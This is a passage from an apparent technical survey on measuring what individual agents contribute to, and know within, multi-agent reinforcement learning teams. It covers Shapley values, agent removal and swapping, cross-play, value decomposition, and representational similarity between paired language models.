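The policies that Bettini and colleagues used in soccer are the sum of a common part and a scaled individual part. This looks like a ready-made division between shared and specialised knowledge, but the division isn't unique. Write c for the scaling factor and let f(o) be any function of the observation. Then

π_i(o) = π_h(o) + c·π_h,i(o) = [π_h(o) + f(o)] + c·[π_h,i(o) − f(o)/c]

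Moving f from the individual parts to the common part doesn't change any agent's action. It also leaves the team's SND unchanged, because shifting all the individual parts by the same amount doesn't affect the distances between them.

For example, suppose that c is 1 and two players respond to an observation by pushing with forces of 1 and 3. The common part could be 2, with individual parts of −1 and +1, or it could be 0, with individual parts of 1 and 3. Switching off the individual parts would leave a force of 2 in the first case and 0 in the second, although the two teams play identically. This is a problem for the suggestion that the common part contains dribbling and the individual parts contain strategy, because a skill that every player has could be in the common part or the individual parts.

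A researcher can avoid the ambiguity by averaging the players' complete policies and measuring each player's deviation from the average. In the example, this always gives an average of 2 and deviations of −1 and +1. The average describes the team but may not be a sensible policy. If one player steers left around an opponent and another steers right, a player following the average policy would run straight into the opponent.

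The players in the five-a-side teams of Bettini and colleagues shared other layers besides the common part. One set of layers summarised the opponents, and another let teammates exchange information and produced a separate summary of the situation for each player. All the players used the same weights in these layers, and the individual parts entered only afterwards. The goalkeeper's distinctive behaviour could therefore depend heavily on shared layers that detect an attack, with its individual part determining only the response. Fitting the same linear probes before and after the individual parts enter would help show where the players' information begins to differ.

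### When exploration degrades a shared representation

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, examine a shared network's internals as well as its results. They placed 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid, where each repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Two players who cooperate each earn a reward of 1 and two who defect earn 0, but defecting earns a higher reward in that round whatever the other player does. All the agents used one Q-network without IDs, which took as input five binary numbers representing the last actions of the agent and its neighbours.

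As exploration during training increased, cooperation collapsed, especially when defection paid well. Weng and Lee report that the network's hidden features for cooperating and defecting became entangled and that the gap between the two actions' estimated values shrank. A smaller gap makes the agents' choices more random, because they cooperate with probability

P(cooperate) = 1 / (1 + e^−(Q_C − Q_D)/τ)

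where τ is the temperature that controls exploration. If τ is 0.1, a gap of 0.1 in favour of cooperating gives a probability of 73%, but a gap of 0.02 gives only 55%.

Weng and Lee conclude that the shared representation causes the failure. To test this, they divided the agents at random into ten groups, each with its own network, and found that this consistently reduced the collapse. This is good evidence that sharing across the whole population contributes to the problem. But each network also learns from only a tenth of the experience, and different groups can adopt different policies, so the test does not isolate the effect of the representation.

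There is also reason to doubt that the network ran out of room for separate features, because its hidden layer has 96 units and its five binary inputs allow only 32 observations. The values of the two actions may have become similar because the neighbours were behaving more randomly, in which case the network's estimates were correct. Replacing the network with a table of 64 values, one for each observation and action, would distinguish these explanations. A table has no hidden features to entangle, so if cooperation still collapsed, pooled experience or the incentives would be a better explanation.

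In another experiment, Weng and Lee added information about training progress and exploration to the agents' observations. This delayed the collapse and partly reversed it in some conditions, which suggests that the original agents lacked information they needed. The same behaviour from a neighbour can call for different responses early and late in training. Each agent received its own reward rather than a team reward, so the result may not carry over to cooks that share a reward for each soup.

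### Moving shared layers to a new task

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Task Multi-Agent Shared Layers are Universal Cognition of Multi-Agent Coordination*, tried to separate knowledge about coordination from knowledge about a particular task. They trained agents on several StarCraft maps at once, with separate early "perception" layers for each map and later "decision" layers shared across all of them. They then froze the decision layers and trained only new perception layers on another map. To let the same decision layers work on maps that allow different actions, the network takes each possible action as an input and outputs a single value for it.

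Decision layers pretrained on three hard maps sped up learning on one new map and improved final results on another, compared with training a whole network from scratch. Layers pretrained on three very hard maps helped on one new map but made no difference on the map bane_vs_bane. Layers pretrained on six maps helped on bane_vs_bane too. All these results come from five seeds. The researchers conclude that the decision layers contain general knowledge of coordination and that more pretraining tasks make it more general.

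Successful transfer shows that the frozen layers contain something useful, which comparing returns within one task could not show, but it may not be knowledge about coordination. The new perception layers include a recurrent memory and receive the observation, the agent's ID, its last action and the possible next actions. They could compute much of the decision and pass the result on in a form that the frozen layers can use. Freezing decision layers with random weights would measure how much the perception layers can do alone. Freezing layers trained on single-agent tasks would show whether the benefit depends on training with teammates.

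Wang and colleagues also moved decision layers trained with VDN into teams that learned with QMIX, and these teams got better final results than QMIX teams trained from scratch. According to their lists, each of the two maps they used was already in the corresponding pretraining set, although they describe the experiment as transfer to new tasks. It is therefore better evidence that the layers work with a second algorithm than that their knowledge extends to new maps. Neither version shows how knowledge is divided within a team, because all the agents use the same decision layers.

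### One language model in every role

Avalon-M1-Mini is a language model with 120 billion parameters that works as an organisation of up to nine agents. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) explains that one copy of the model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight other copies as specialists. The chief executive writes their role descriptions, decides which tools they can use and can dismiss them. The agents communicate through a message board and share files. Training gives everything they write the same credit for the collective result, without estimating each agent's contribution.

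All the copies have the same weights, so they differ only in their context, which includes the role description, the messages they have read and the work they have done so far. In software-building tasks, the share of specialists hired as team leads rose from about 1% to 11% during training, and the share of attempts with peer review rose from 40% to 67%. These figures describe how the organisations arranged their work. They don't show that the reviewer and the developer know different things before the task begins, since either copy could have received either role.

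The performance gains are not clear evidence of complementary knowledge either. On a benchmark of mathematical proofs, the organisation with eight specialists scored 39.0%, compared with 23.8% for a single agent. But across the benchmarks, a single agent that could write as much text as the whole organisation recovered about four fifths of the organisation's gain. Much of the benefit therefore came from writing more text, which one copy could also do, although the researchers estimate that it took about three times as long.

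A specialist can still learn things during a task that no other agent knows. To measure this, a researcher could replace a specialist halfway through with a new copy that has the same role description but none of its history. In this system, however, the new copy could read its predecessor's full record, the message board and a shared archive. The researcher would have to block access to the predecessor's record and posts, because otherwise the copy's success would show only that the organisation had kept the information elsewhere.

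## Testing agents alone, removed and with other partners

In an intervention, the researcher changes which agents take part, for example by replacing a specialist halfway through a task, and measures how the team's return changes. This can show whether the team's return depends on what an agent encodes, which probes and similarity scores only describe. For any of these tests, the researcher should freeze the weights, use the same starting states before and after the change, and repeat the test on teams from several seeds.

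### Running one agent alone

In a solo test, one trained agent does the usual task while its teammates are absent or stand still. A high return is strong evidence that the agent itself knows how to do the task, because its own network must contain everything it used. A low return is harder to interpret, because the agent may lack a skill, the task may physically require two agents, or the agent may have the skill but not use it without an active partner.

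*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* includes tests of agents working alone in two Overcooked kitchens. Each cook is a small language model with its own adapter. It picks from a menu of possible actions, such as putting an onion in a pot, and a program works out the individual moves. In the kitchen called Asymmetric Advantages, counters separate the cooks, but each can reach everything needed to make a soup. In Forced Coordination, one side has the ingredients and the other has the pots and the serving window. The table gives soups delivered per episode.

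| Kitchen | First cook alone | Second cook alone | Both cooks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 4 | 2 | 6.80 |
| Forced Coordination | 0 | 0 | 7.57 |

In Asymmetric Advantages, both cooks had learned the whole task. When they worked together, the first chose to load onions about 69% of the time, the second chose to wait 72% of the time, and they passed nothing across the counters. The paper concludes that one cook did the work while the other idled.

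The scores don't quite fit that description. If the second cook contributed nothing, the first should have delivered nearly seven soups alone, not four. Either the second cook did more than its waiting suggests, or the first worked less well without a partner. Both cooks could reach the same two pots, so one could have finished soups the other started, with no need to pass anything over a counter. The paper doesn't state how many episodes the solo scores cover or how it removed the partner, so the gap may also be partly noise.

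The zeros in Forced Coordination are weak evidence of what each cook learned, because the layout prevents even a perfect cook from delivering soup alone. The comparison with the untrained model is better evidence. That model delivered no soups and the trained pair delivered 7.57, so training must have taught the cooks to pass items to each other. A researcher could test how much of the task each cook knows by moving that cook to a kitchen where it can reach everything.

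### Private adapters, eaters and cleaners

The same study compared private adapters with a single adapter for the whole team. Two of its games have seven agents. In Cleanup, they eat apples that regrow only while the river is clean, and cleaning earns no direct reward. In Commons Harvest, they pick apples from six patches, and a patch dies if they pick it bare. The scores are averages over 20 episodes.

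| Game | Private adapters | One shared adapter | Untrained model with the menu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cleanup (apples) | 93.25 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Asymmetric Advantages (soups) | 6.80 | 2.25 | 0.20 |
| Commons Harvest (apples) | 95.68 | 90.44 | 76.63 |

The shared adapter failed almost completely in Cleanup, where some agents have to clean while others eat, but did nearly as well as private adapters in Commons Harvest, where every agent can do the same thing. During training in Cleanup, it occasionally reached about 55 apples in a round and then fell back. The paper argues that one adapter could not hold both roles at once. This is plausible and resembles the interference that Christianos and colleagues suspected in their coloured-landmark task. The sample prompts include each agent's number, so the shared adapter had a cue for treating the agents differently but apparently did not learn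 to use it.

This comparison is less certain than the size of the gap suggests. Each score in the table comes from one training seed, so the 20 episodes measure only how much a single trained team's score varies. The comparison also used an earlier version of the menu, for which the researchers chose by hand the rules that hide impossible actions. Seven private adapters have seven times as many trained weights as one shared adapter of the same rank, so a shared adapter with seven times the rank would be a useful control. The researchers repeated the private-adapter method with five seeds on each of four models, and average scores in Cleanup ranged from 60.25 to 105.69. Those runs have no shared-adapter counterpart.

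With private adapters, the Cleanup team split into three eaters, three cleaners and one agent that hardly moved. Maps of the agents' movements support this, with eaters in the orchard and cleaners along the river. The paper reports about 57 to 60 apples for each eater, or at least 171 in total, but an average team return of only 93.25, which it defines as the total number of apples eaten. It does not explain the difference. The division of roles may well be real, but the individual counts cannot describe an average episode, and the researchers checked the roles on only one seed.

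Private adapters did not guarantee specialisation either. In another version, agents with private adapters wrote out their actions instead of choosing from a menu. All seven ate apples, and the one that ate the most changed from episode to episode. The team averaged 59.70 apples, with a standard deviation of 47.66.

### Removing or replacing one agent

A researcher can measure what one agent contributes by removing it from the team and running the others without it. The fall in return is the agent's marginal contribution. If the return stays the same, the team did not need that agent, although it may still need what the agent knows. For example, if any two of the three cleaners can keep the river clean enough, removing any one of them does not lower the return, but removing all three stops the apples from growing.

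The researcher also has to decide what takes the agent's place, and the choice can reverse the result. In Commons Harvest, the untrained model stripped all six patches by about step 200. The trained team kept about 2.5 alive until the end, with roughly two agents picking apples while the others waited. Removing a waiting agent would probably change little, because it was picking almost nothing, and so would not show that the agent had learned restraint. Replacing it with an untrained agent could show this, because the newcomer could destroy the patches.

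Testing one agent at a time can also miss knowledge that two agents hold together. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024), in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, describe a game in which three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. If each chooses 1 with probability ⅓, the team wins 4/9 of the time. Now replace some of these agents with partners that have divided the work, one always choosing 1 and the other always choosing 0:

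- With only the agent that always chooses 1, the team wins if both others choose 0, which has probability ⅔ × ⅔ = 4/9.
- With only the agent that always chooses 0, exactly one of the others must choose 1, which has probability 2 × ⅓ × ⅔ = 4/9.
- With both, the team wins if the remaining agent chooses 0, which has probability ⅔.

Adding either newcomer alone does not raise the chance of winning, but adding both raises it from 44% to 67%. Researchers should therefore replace pairs as well as individuals when the team is small enough.

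### Shapley values and their blind spot

The Shapley value summarises all possible removals in one number per agent. Let N be the full team of n agents and v(S) the return of a smaller team S. Agent i's value is

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The second bracket is what agent i adds to team S, and the first is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With two agents, each order has a weight of ½:

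φ_1 = ½[v(1) − v(∅)] + ½[v(1,2) − v(2)]

Shapley values don't distinguish perfect redundancy from perfect complementarity between two agents. If either agent is enough on its own, agent 1 adds 1 to the team's value only when it joins first. If the team needs both, agent 1 adds 1 only when it joins second. Its Shapley value, the average over the two joining orders, is ½ in both cases.

The separate terms give information that is lost in the average. The table includes the two kitchens, with the return for no cooks set to 0. The last column is the interaction, v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅), which is negative when agents duplicate each other's work and positive when they need each other.

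| Team | Each agent alone | Loss when each is removed | Shapley values | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either agent suffices | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 |
| Each earns half independently | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Only both together succeed | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 4, 2 | 4.8, 2.8 | 4.4, 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Forced Coordination | 0, 0 | 7.57, 7.57 | 3.79, 3.79 | 7.57 |

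In Asymmetric Advantages, the interaction is 0.8 soups, less than half the standard deviation between episodes, which is consistent with two cooks working separately at different speeds. Calculating Shapley values for a team of two requires the solo scores, so there is little reason to report the values without them.

Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, calculated Shapley values for trained teams. In one experiment, three predators with speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0 chased a single prey. Over five trained models, the fastest predator had the highest value and the slowest had a value near 0, matching how often each caught the prey. The values tracked contribution well, but a fast predator can contribute more without having learned more. Running its network in a slower body would help separate the effect of its speed from the effect of what it learned.

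In Harvest, another apple-picking game, five of six agents had similar values and the sixth had a value close to 0. Heuillet and colleagues then removed the sixth agent completely. The return stayed at around 450, and the other agents' values hardly changed. When they watched the agents play, they saw the sixth wandering around without picking apples.

### Cheaper measures of importance

A team of ten agents has 1,024 possible subsets, and testing each one takes many episodes. Heuillet and colleagues sampled subsets at random instead of testing them all. In a version of the predator task where all the predators had the same speed, the sampled values differed from the exact ones by 5% on average. Running 1,000 samples for a five-agent Harvest team still took about ten hours on a six-core processor.

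Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, propose a cheaper measure called Agent Importance. At every step, they copy the simulator once for each agent and compare the team's reward with the reward when that agent does nothing:

importance of i = (1/T) · Σ_t (r_t − r_t,−i)

Here r_t is the team's reward at step t, r_t,−i is its reward if agent i does nothing at that step, and T is the number of steps. A team of ten needs only 11 simulated steps for each real one. Mahjoub and colleagues report that the measure correlates strongly with Shapley values in a foraging game and a warehouse task. They also found that agents trained with MAA2C contributed more equally than those trained with MAPPO in the foraging game. This suggests another way to look at the performance gap that Khlifi and colleagues tried to explain with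 policy entropy. Agents in teams without parameter sharing contributed less evenly, and those teams performed worse.

Removing each agent in turn from the full team distinguishes two agents that can each succeed alone from two that succeed only together, whereas Shapley values are the same for both pairs. In a one-step task, each agent's importance is 0 in the first pair and 1 in the second. A score of 0 is still ambiguous, because a useless agent gets it too.

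The larger problem is that Agent Importance misses contributions that are rewarded later. Suppose one cook loads all the onions and the other serves all the soups. If the server does nothing at the moment of delivery, the team loses 20 points at that step. If the onion cook does nothing for one step, the team loses no reward at that step, so the onion cook's importance is 0, even though there would be no soup without it. Agent Importance suits tasks where agents earn the reward at the moment they act, such as lifting food together, much better than tasks where one agent's work lets another earn the reward later.

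### When removal puts teammates in unfamiliar states

Removing an agent for a whole episode captures its delayed contributions, but it also puts the remaining agents in situations they rarely saw in training. Suppose a dish cook always trained with a partner who kept the pots full. Without the partner, the pots stay empty, and the dish cook has rarely seen an empty pot so late in an episode. It may stand beside the pot until time runs out, even if its network can load onions in more familiar situations. The fall in return then reflects both the loss of the partner's work and the dish cook's poor response to an unfamiliar situation. If the dish cook has memory, its whole history is unfamiliar too.

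An agent's Shapley value also depends on how the researcher removes the agent. Heuillet and colleagues tried three substitutes for a missing agent's actions: doing nothing, acting at random and copying another agent's action. In Harvest, the Shapley values calculated with idle and copied actions differed by 73.1 reward units on average, which is large for a team with a total return of about 450. Heuillet and colleagues recommend idle substitutes, arguing that moving ones disrupt the game and so lower the values.

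That explanation is doubtful. Exact Shapley values add up to the return of the full team minus the return of a team made up entirely of substitutes. The full team's return doesn't depend on the choice of substitute, so if random substitutes lower the values overall, a team of them must earn more than a team that stands still, perhaps by picking some apples by accident. Idle substitutes are still a sensible default, but in Overcooked a motionless cook can block a corridor.

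Removing an agent can lower the team's return partly because the remaining agents face unfamiliar situations. The simplest way to check how much this contributes is to compare their observations with those recorded from the full team. If the two sets soon stop overlapping, the return is a poor guide to what the remaining agents know. The researcher can also copy the simulator's state partway through a full-team episode, make one agent idle for 1, 10 or 50 steps before letting it resume, and plot the loss in return against the length of the absence.

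Replacing the missing agent with a script is a more specific test. If a script that drops onions into the pot at the usual rate restores the return, the team needed only the onions from that cook. Researchers can also train the remaining agents briefly without their partner. If they recover much faster than new agents learn the task, they probably already had most of the necessary skills, although some of the improvement will be new learning.

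### Exchanging two agents' networks

Swapping two agents' networks disturbs the task less than removing an agent, because the number of agents stays the same. At the start of an episode, the researcher runs the onion cook's network from the dish cook's position and the dish cook's network from the onion cook's. Both networks must have the same observation and action spaces.

If the return holds after the cooks' networks swap positions and their jobs move with them, each network has a preferred job but can do it from either position. If the return holds and the jobs stay with the positions, both networks can do both jobs and choose between them by situation, which is good evidence of shared knowledge. If the return falls, at least one network can't do what its new position requires, or the two no longer work well together. Bettini and colleagues ran a one-sided version of this test when they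 evaluated their goalkeeper's policy from its teammates' positions.

Running two copies of the same network helps to explain a drop in performance after agents exchange positions. If two copies of the onion cook's network do as well as the original team, that network can handle both positions, and the dish cook's network failed after the exchange. A poor result is less informative because two copies can get in each other's way. In a narrow corridor, for example, both may step aside at the same moment and then both step forward.

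Private adapters are easy to exchange, because the researcher only has to load each one for the other agent. In Cleanup, giving a cleaner's adapter to an eater would show whether the role moves with the adapter. Because each adapter trained with only one agent number in its prompt, the researcher should run the exchange twice, once moving the numbers with the adapters and once leaving them in place. In a fully shared network, the equivalent test is to exchange agent IDs.

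### Cross-play and the lever game

Cross-play pairs agents from separately trained teams. Suppose two agents each pull a left or a right lever and earn a reward of 1 if they choose the same one. One team has learned to pull left and another to pull right.

| | Second agent from the left team | Second agent from the right team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First agent from the left team | 1 | 0 |
| First agent from the right team | 0 | 1 |

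Both teams score perfectly, yet every mixed pair fails. They fail because each agent's choice works only with a partner that follows the same convention, not because the agents lack skill. High scores within teams and low scores across them therefore indicate team-specific conventions. The full table of scores is more useful than its average. If five of ten teams pull left and five pull right, 44% of mixed pairs still succeed, and only the individual scores show that there are two groups of compatible teams.

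*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a game in which two agents get a reward only if they pull the same one of ten levers. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other. Agents trained in the usual way scored 1 with their training partners but failed completely with separately trained ones. Separately trained agents can't agree in advance on one of the nine identical levers, and two that each pick one at random match only 1/9 of the time. The paper's method, other-play, randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of the task in the partner's view during training. Agents trained this way learned to pull the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out, and scored 0.9 with both familiar and unfamiliar partners.

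Relabelling can also help show why a pair fails. If a researcher swaps the labels "left" and "right" for the agent from the team that pulls right, it pulls left and the mixed pair scores 1, so the two teams had learned the same solution with different labels. In a kitchen with mirror symmetry, the researcher could reflect one agent's observations and moves in the same way. If no relabelling makes the pair succeed, the teams differ in more than an arbitrary choice between equivalent options.

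Wang, Durugkar and colleagues tested cross-play in larger teams. They trained teams with five algorithms, using several seeds for each, on a predator–prey task and four StarCraft battles. Teams whose members trained together (matched seeds) earned higher returns overall than teams that combined members from different runs of the same algorithm (mismatched seeds). The researchers needed teammates with distinct conventions for a later experiment, so they kept only tasks where this difference was significant and dropped four others, including a battle between equal groups of eight marines. Their results therefore show that such conventions can develop but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

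They also combined teams trained by different algorithms. For a team of M agents, they took N from one team and M − N from the other, tried every N from 1 to M − 1, and averaged the returns. These are some of the results for VDN and QMIX:

| Task | VDN team | QMIX team | Combined teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three predators chasing one prey | 14.3 | 23.3 | 8.7 |
| Five marines against six | 17.2 | 17.9 | 12.2 |
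| Ten marines against eleven | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.0 |

The predators did worse in combined teams than in either original team, as we would expect if the teams had learned incompatible conventions. The ten marines lost only about one point, so most of what they needed from each other was not specific to their own team. Combining teams can also put two agents in the same role and leave another role unfilled, so the researcher should first match roles by behaviour.

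Cross-play scores depend on the partner's skill as well as on compatibility. In a battle between three stalkers and five zealots, VDN agents averaged 9.9 with their own teammates and 13.7 with QMIX agents, although the confidence intervals overlap. Teams that combined them with agents trained to adapt to varied teammates averaged 19.4. The VDN agents could evidently be part of a successful team even though their own team did poorly. A mixed team's score is therefore best compared with the scores of both original teams.

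### How much agents rely on each other

Two teams can earn the same return while relying on each other to very different degrees. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, measure this reliance directly from recorded episodes. They describe each action by the facts that must be true before it and the facts it makes true. Two actions by different agents are interdependent if the effects of the earlier one are among the conditions of the later one:

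effects(a_j at time t) ⊆ conditions(a_i at time t + k)

Two cooks are interdependent when one puts an onion on a counter and the other picks it up. This interdependence is constructive if the onion ends up in a delivered soup and the cooks are not just passing it back and forth.

The researchers tested agents from four methods designed for working with unfamiliar partners. In a kitchen where cooperation was optional, agents from two of the methods, COLE and HSP, earned the same return of 120 points when paired with copies of themselves. But the COLE pair had 10.23 constructive interdependencies on average, while the HSP pair had 1.82.

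In a study with human partners, the correlation between reward and constructive interdependence was 0.81 where the layout required cooperation and 0.19 where it did not. The higher correlation is partly due to the layout itself, because in Forced Coordination the ingredients for every soup have to cross the counter, so making more soups requires more hand-offs. The best human–agent teams there earned 100 or 120 points with 20 to 25 constructive interdependencies. If a soup earns the usual 20 points, that is about four interdependencies per soup, which would fit passing three onions and a dish.

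Agents often failed to respond when their partners tried to cooperate. Biswas and colleagues paired them with a scripted cook that kept putting onions on the counter. COLE agents ignored 89% of these offers, and HSP agents ignored all of them. In the optional kitchen, agents also ignored 70% to 98% of human partners' offers. Some of those may not have been offers, because the measure counts any item that a partner could use, and people sometimes put things down for other reasons. The scripted test is clearer because the script's purpose is known. It shows that these agents made little or no use of this kind of help, although they may have been able to make soup well alone.

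The measure covers objects that one agent leaves for another, but not conventions such as who gives way in a corridor. A high count also doesn't show that the team needs the hand-offs. In preliminary experiments, Biswas and colleagues rewarded agents for constructive interdependence during training, and the agents relied on each other more while their task reward stayed about the same. To test whether a trained team needs its hand-offs, a researcher could block the counter and see whether the return falls.

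## Why individual weights do not settle what the team can do

In general, a team's return cannot be predicted from separate measurements of each agent, however accurate they are. Such measurements would take less computation than removing, exchanging or re-pairing agents, which all require running the team many times.

A team's expected return is an average over everything that could happen in an episode:

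J = Σ_τ P(τ) · G(τ)

Here τ is one possible episode, G(τ) is the total reward the team collects in it, and P(τ) is its probability. P(τ) is the product of the probability of the starting state, the probability of every agent's action at every step, and the environment's probabilities for the states and observations that follow. The communication channel counts as part of the environment because it determines which messages reach which agents. Since these terms are multiplied, the effect of one agent's policy on J depends on the other agents' policies and on the environment.

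### Two bits and one answer

Suppose agent 1 sees a random bit, x₁, and agent 2 sees another, x₂. The bits are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Agent 1 sends agent 2 a one-bit message, and the team receives a reward of 1 if agent 2 then correctly answers whether the bits differ.

At the start, the uncertainty about the answer y is 1 bit. Learning that x₁ is 0 doesn't reduce it, because x₂ is still equally likely to match or differ. Learning x₂ alone doesn't help either, but the two bits together determine the answer. Mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, gives

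I(x₁; y) = 1 − 1 = 0

I(x₂; y) = 1 − 1 = 0

I(x₁, x₂; y) = 1 − 0 = 1

Before the message is sent, a probe for the answer would therefore perform at chance on either agent's activations. A linear probe fitted to both agents' activations together would do no better, because the answer depends on the product of the bits (written as −1 and +1), not on a weighted sum of them.

Agent 1 might have learned to send its bit unchanged or flipped. Agent 2 might have learned to answer "different" when the message differs from its own bit or when the two match. This gives four possible teams:

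| Agent 1 sends | Agent 2 answers "different" when the message and its bit | Success | Success with the channel cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| its bit | differ | 100% | 50% |
| its bit | match | 0% | 50% |
| the flipped bit | differ | 0% | 50% |
| the flipped bit | match | 100% | 50% |

The usual measurements of single agents are the same for all four teams. Agent 1's message carries 1 bit about x₁, agent 2's answer depends on both of its inputs, every policy has zero entropy, and agent 2 scores 50% without a partner. The message units of the two versions of agent 1 have a CKA of 1, because CKA ignores a change of sign. As in the lever game, success depends on whether the agents' conventions match.

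The return can also change while the weights stay the same. Cutting the channel brings every team to 50%, and rewarding the opposite answer would reverse which teams succeed.

After the message arrives, a probe could find the answer in agent 2's activations. But that result depends on what agent 1 sent, so it measures both agents together.

### Why VDN's separate scores do not help

VDN appears to avoid the problem, because it learns a score for each agent and these scores add up to the team's value. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) examines the scores in Fetch, a game in which the team earns 3 points when either agent picks up an object and 5 when either returns one. The paper reports that the scores generally divided the team's value according to which agent was responsible for each event.

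The total does not determine this split, because a constant can move from one agent's scores to the other's without changing the sum, as with the two cooks' scores earlier. The shift does not affect the training loss, which depends only on the sum, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020) gives the general result that each agent's score can include an arbitrary extra term, as long as the extra terms always sum to 0 across the team.

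The extra terms can vary with anything both agents observe. Suppose two cooks can see that the pot holds k onions. Adding 2k to all of one cook's scores and subtracting 2k from all of the other's leaves the total and every choice unchanged. But the first cook's scores now rise more as the pot fills, and the second's rise less or fall. Someone reading a plot of the scores over time could therefore credit the wrong cook.

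The Fetch agents had less of this freedom because they often could not see each other's rewards and they shared weights, which rules out a constant shift unless the network also receives agent IDs. The sensible split in that game may therefore be partly due to the design, and separate networks in a fully visible kitchen might not produce such a split.

The gap between one agent's scores for two actions is more meaningful, because the extra terms cancel, but it also depends on how the teammates acted in the training data. Take a one-step task that gives a reward of 1 if two agents choose different directions. If agent 2 went right in 90% of the data, independently of agent 1, the best additive fit scores agent 1's "left" 0.8 higher than its "right" (0.9 − 0.1). The gap would be 0 if agent 2 had instead gone each way half the time.

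More flexible decompositions can represent more kinds of dependence between agents, but *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that they also train the individual scores only indirectly, through the joint value. *NA²Q* (2023) adds terms for groups of agents, which suits tasks where a reward depends on a combination of actions. But a term for a pair can generally absorb part of a term for one agent, so the split between terms is not unique without a further rule.

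### What the complete weights determine

The team's return in the bit game still depends on its weights. If we know every agent's complete weights and the full rules of the environment and channel, we know every term in the formula for J. In the bit game, we can calculate the return by hand from four cases.

An Overcooked team has too many possible episodes to list. For a small task, a researcher can instead track the probability of each combination of environment state and agent memories, but the number of combinations multiplies with each added agent. In practice, a researcher would load the weights into a simulator and sample episodes, which amounts to running the team. The limit therefore applies to separate summaries of the agents, and to what anyone can work out without running the team or doing an equivalent calculation.

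### When one agent is enough

A solo success, like those of the cooks in Asymmetric Advantages, proves that at least one member of the team has the skill. The team may still do worse than that agent did alone, because a partner can get in the way or prompt it to behave differently.

An agent's weights can also prove that something is impossible, without any need to test different partners. If agent 2's network gives zero weight to the message input, agent 2 succeeds in the bit game 50% of the time, whatever agent 1 sends.

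Individual scores are sufficient when the agents don't affect one another. If two cooks work in separate kitchens, the team's return is the sum of their individual returns. If N independent agents attempt one problem and only one has to succeed, the team's chance is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

where p is each agent's chance on that problem. Using an average p over many problems can badly overstate the result. Suppose an agent always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Its average is 50%, and the formula predicts 94% for four copies, but they would still solve only half.

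One agent can replace another without changing the return if both give the same action probabilities after every possible history, even if their weights differ. If the two policies are only close, differing on at most a share ε of their probability after every history, the replacement changes the course of an H-step episode with probability at most Hε, so the return can change by up to Hε times its full range. With ε = 0.001 and 400 steps, that is 40% of the range. A small average difference on a probe set guarantees even less, since the policies might disagree at a step that decides the return.

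### Similarity and cooperation in 276 pairs of language models

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* provides the strongest evidence that internal measurements predict joint outcomes. It studied 276 pairs of models, including each of the 23 models paired with a copy of itself. The researchers compared the models' activations at the last token of about 1,000 texts, and the average linear CKA scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.92.

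Each pair then played four games that reward cooperation or anticipating the partner. The last column shows the fitted change in score if CKA on general text rose from 0 to 1.

| Game | What the models do | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word guessing | One gives a one-word hint, and the other guesses the word | +88.2% |
| Public goods | Each pays into a pot that grows by 30% and is split equally | +34.8% |
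| Divide a dollar | Each demands a share, and both get nothing if the demands exceed $1 | +29.9% |
| Beauty contest | Each picks a number and scores more the closer it is to two-thirds of their average | +4.5% |

The fitted number of correct guesses rises from about 9 out of 26 for the least similar pairs to about 15 for the most similar. The effects were significant in all four games with each of the four sets of texts the researchers used to measure similarity.

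More similar models produced less varied writing in some creative tasks. In four writing tasks, pairs of models brainstormed separately, read the combined ideas and then each wrote their own version. The fitted number of distinct haikus among ten attempts fell from about 5.6 for the least similar pair to 2.8 for the most similar. Similar pairs also wrote less varied biographies, but the effect on stories was not significant. Writing quality showed no consistent trend.

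To test whether similarity mattered only because similar models make similar choices, the researchers controlled for the difference between the two models' numerical choices. Similarity still predicted outcomes in the public goods and divide-a-dollar games, but not in the beauty contest. The main trends also remained after they controlled for the gap between the models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

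A further analysis controlled for whether the models were identical, belonged to the same family, shared a tokenizer or differed in size. Similarity remained the strongest predictor of cooperation, with a coefficient of 0.060 (p = 0.001), but the effect is small. According to the text, going from the lowest similarity to the highest raises the outcome by 0.06 standard deviations. But a figure caption implies that the researchers rescaled the outcomes to run from 0 to 1, in which case the rise is 6% of the range.

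Similarity in the first third of the layers was most strongly associated with both cooperation and novelty. The researchers suggest that a shared basic grounding in words and meanings helps models cooperate. They also say that similarity may be a proxy for factors they could not measure, such as overlap in training data.

This evidence is compatible with the argument from the bit game because CKA compares two agents rather than summarizing each one separately. The study also found an average trend, which can hold even if CKA is wrong about particular pairs. The models had not trained together, so they had not formed shared conventions. For teammates, a mismatch in conventions could outweigh the benefit of similar representations. A direct test would calculate CKA for many cross-play pairs in Overcooked and check how accurately it predicts the returns of pairs left out of the analysis.

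### Swarms with and without messages

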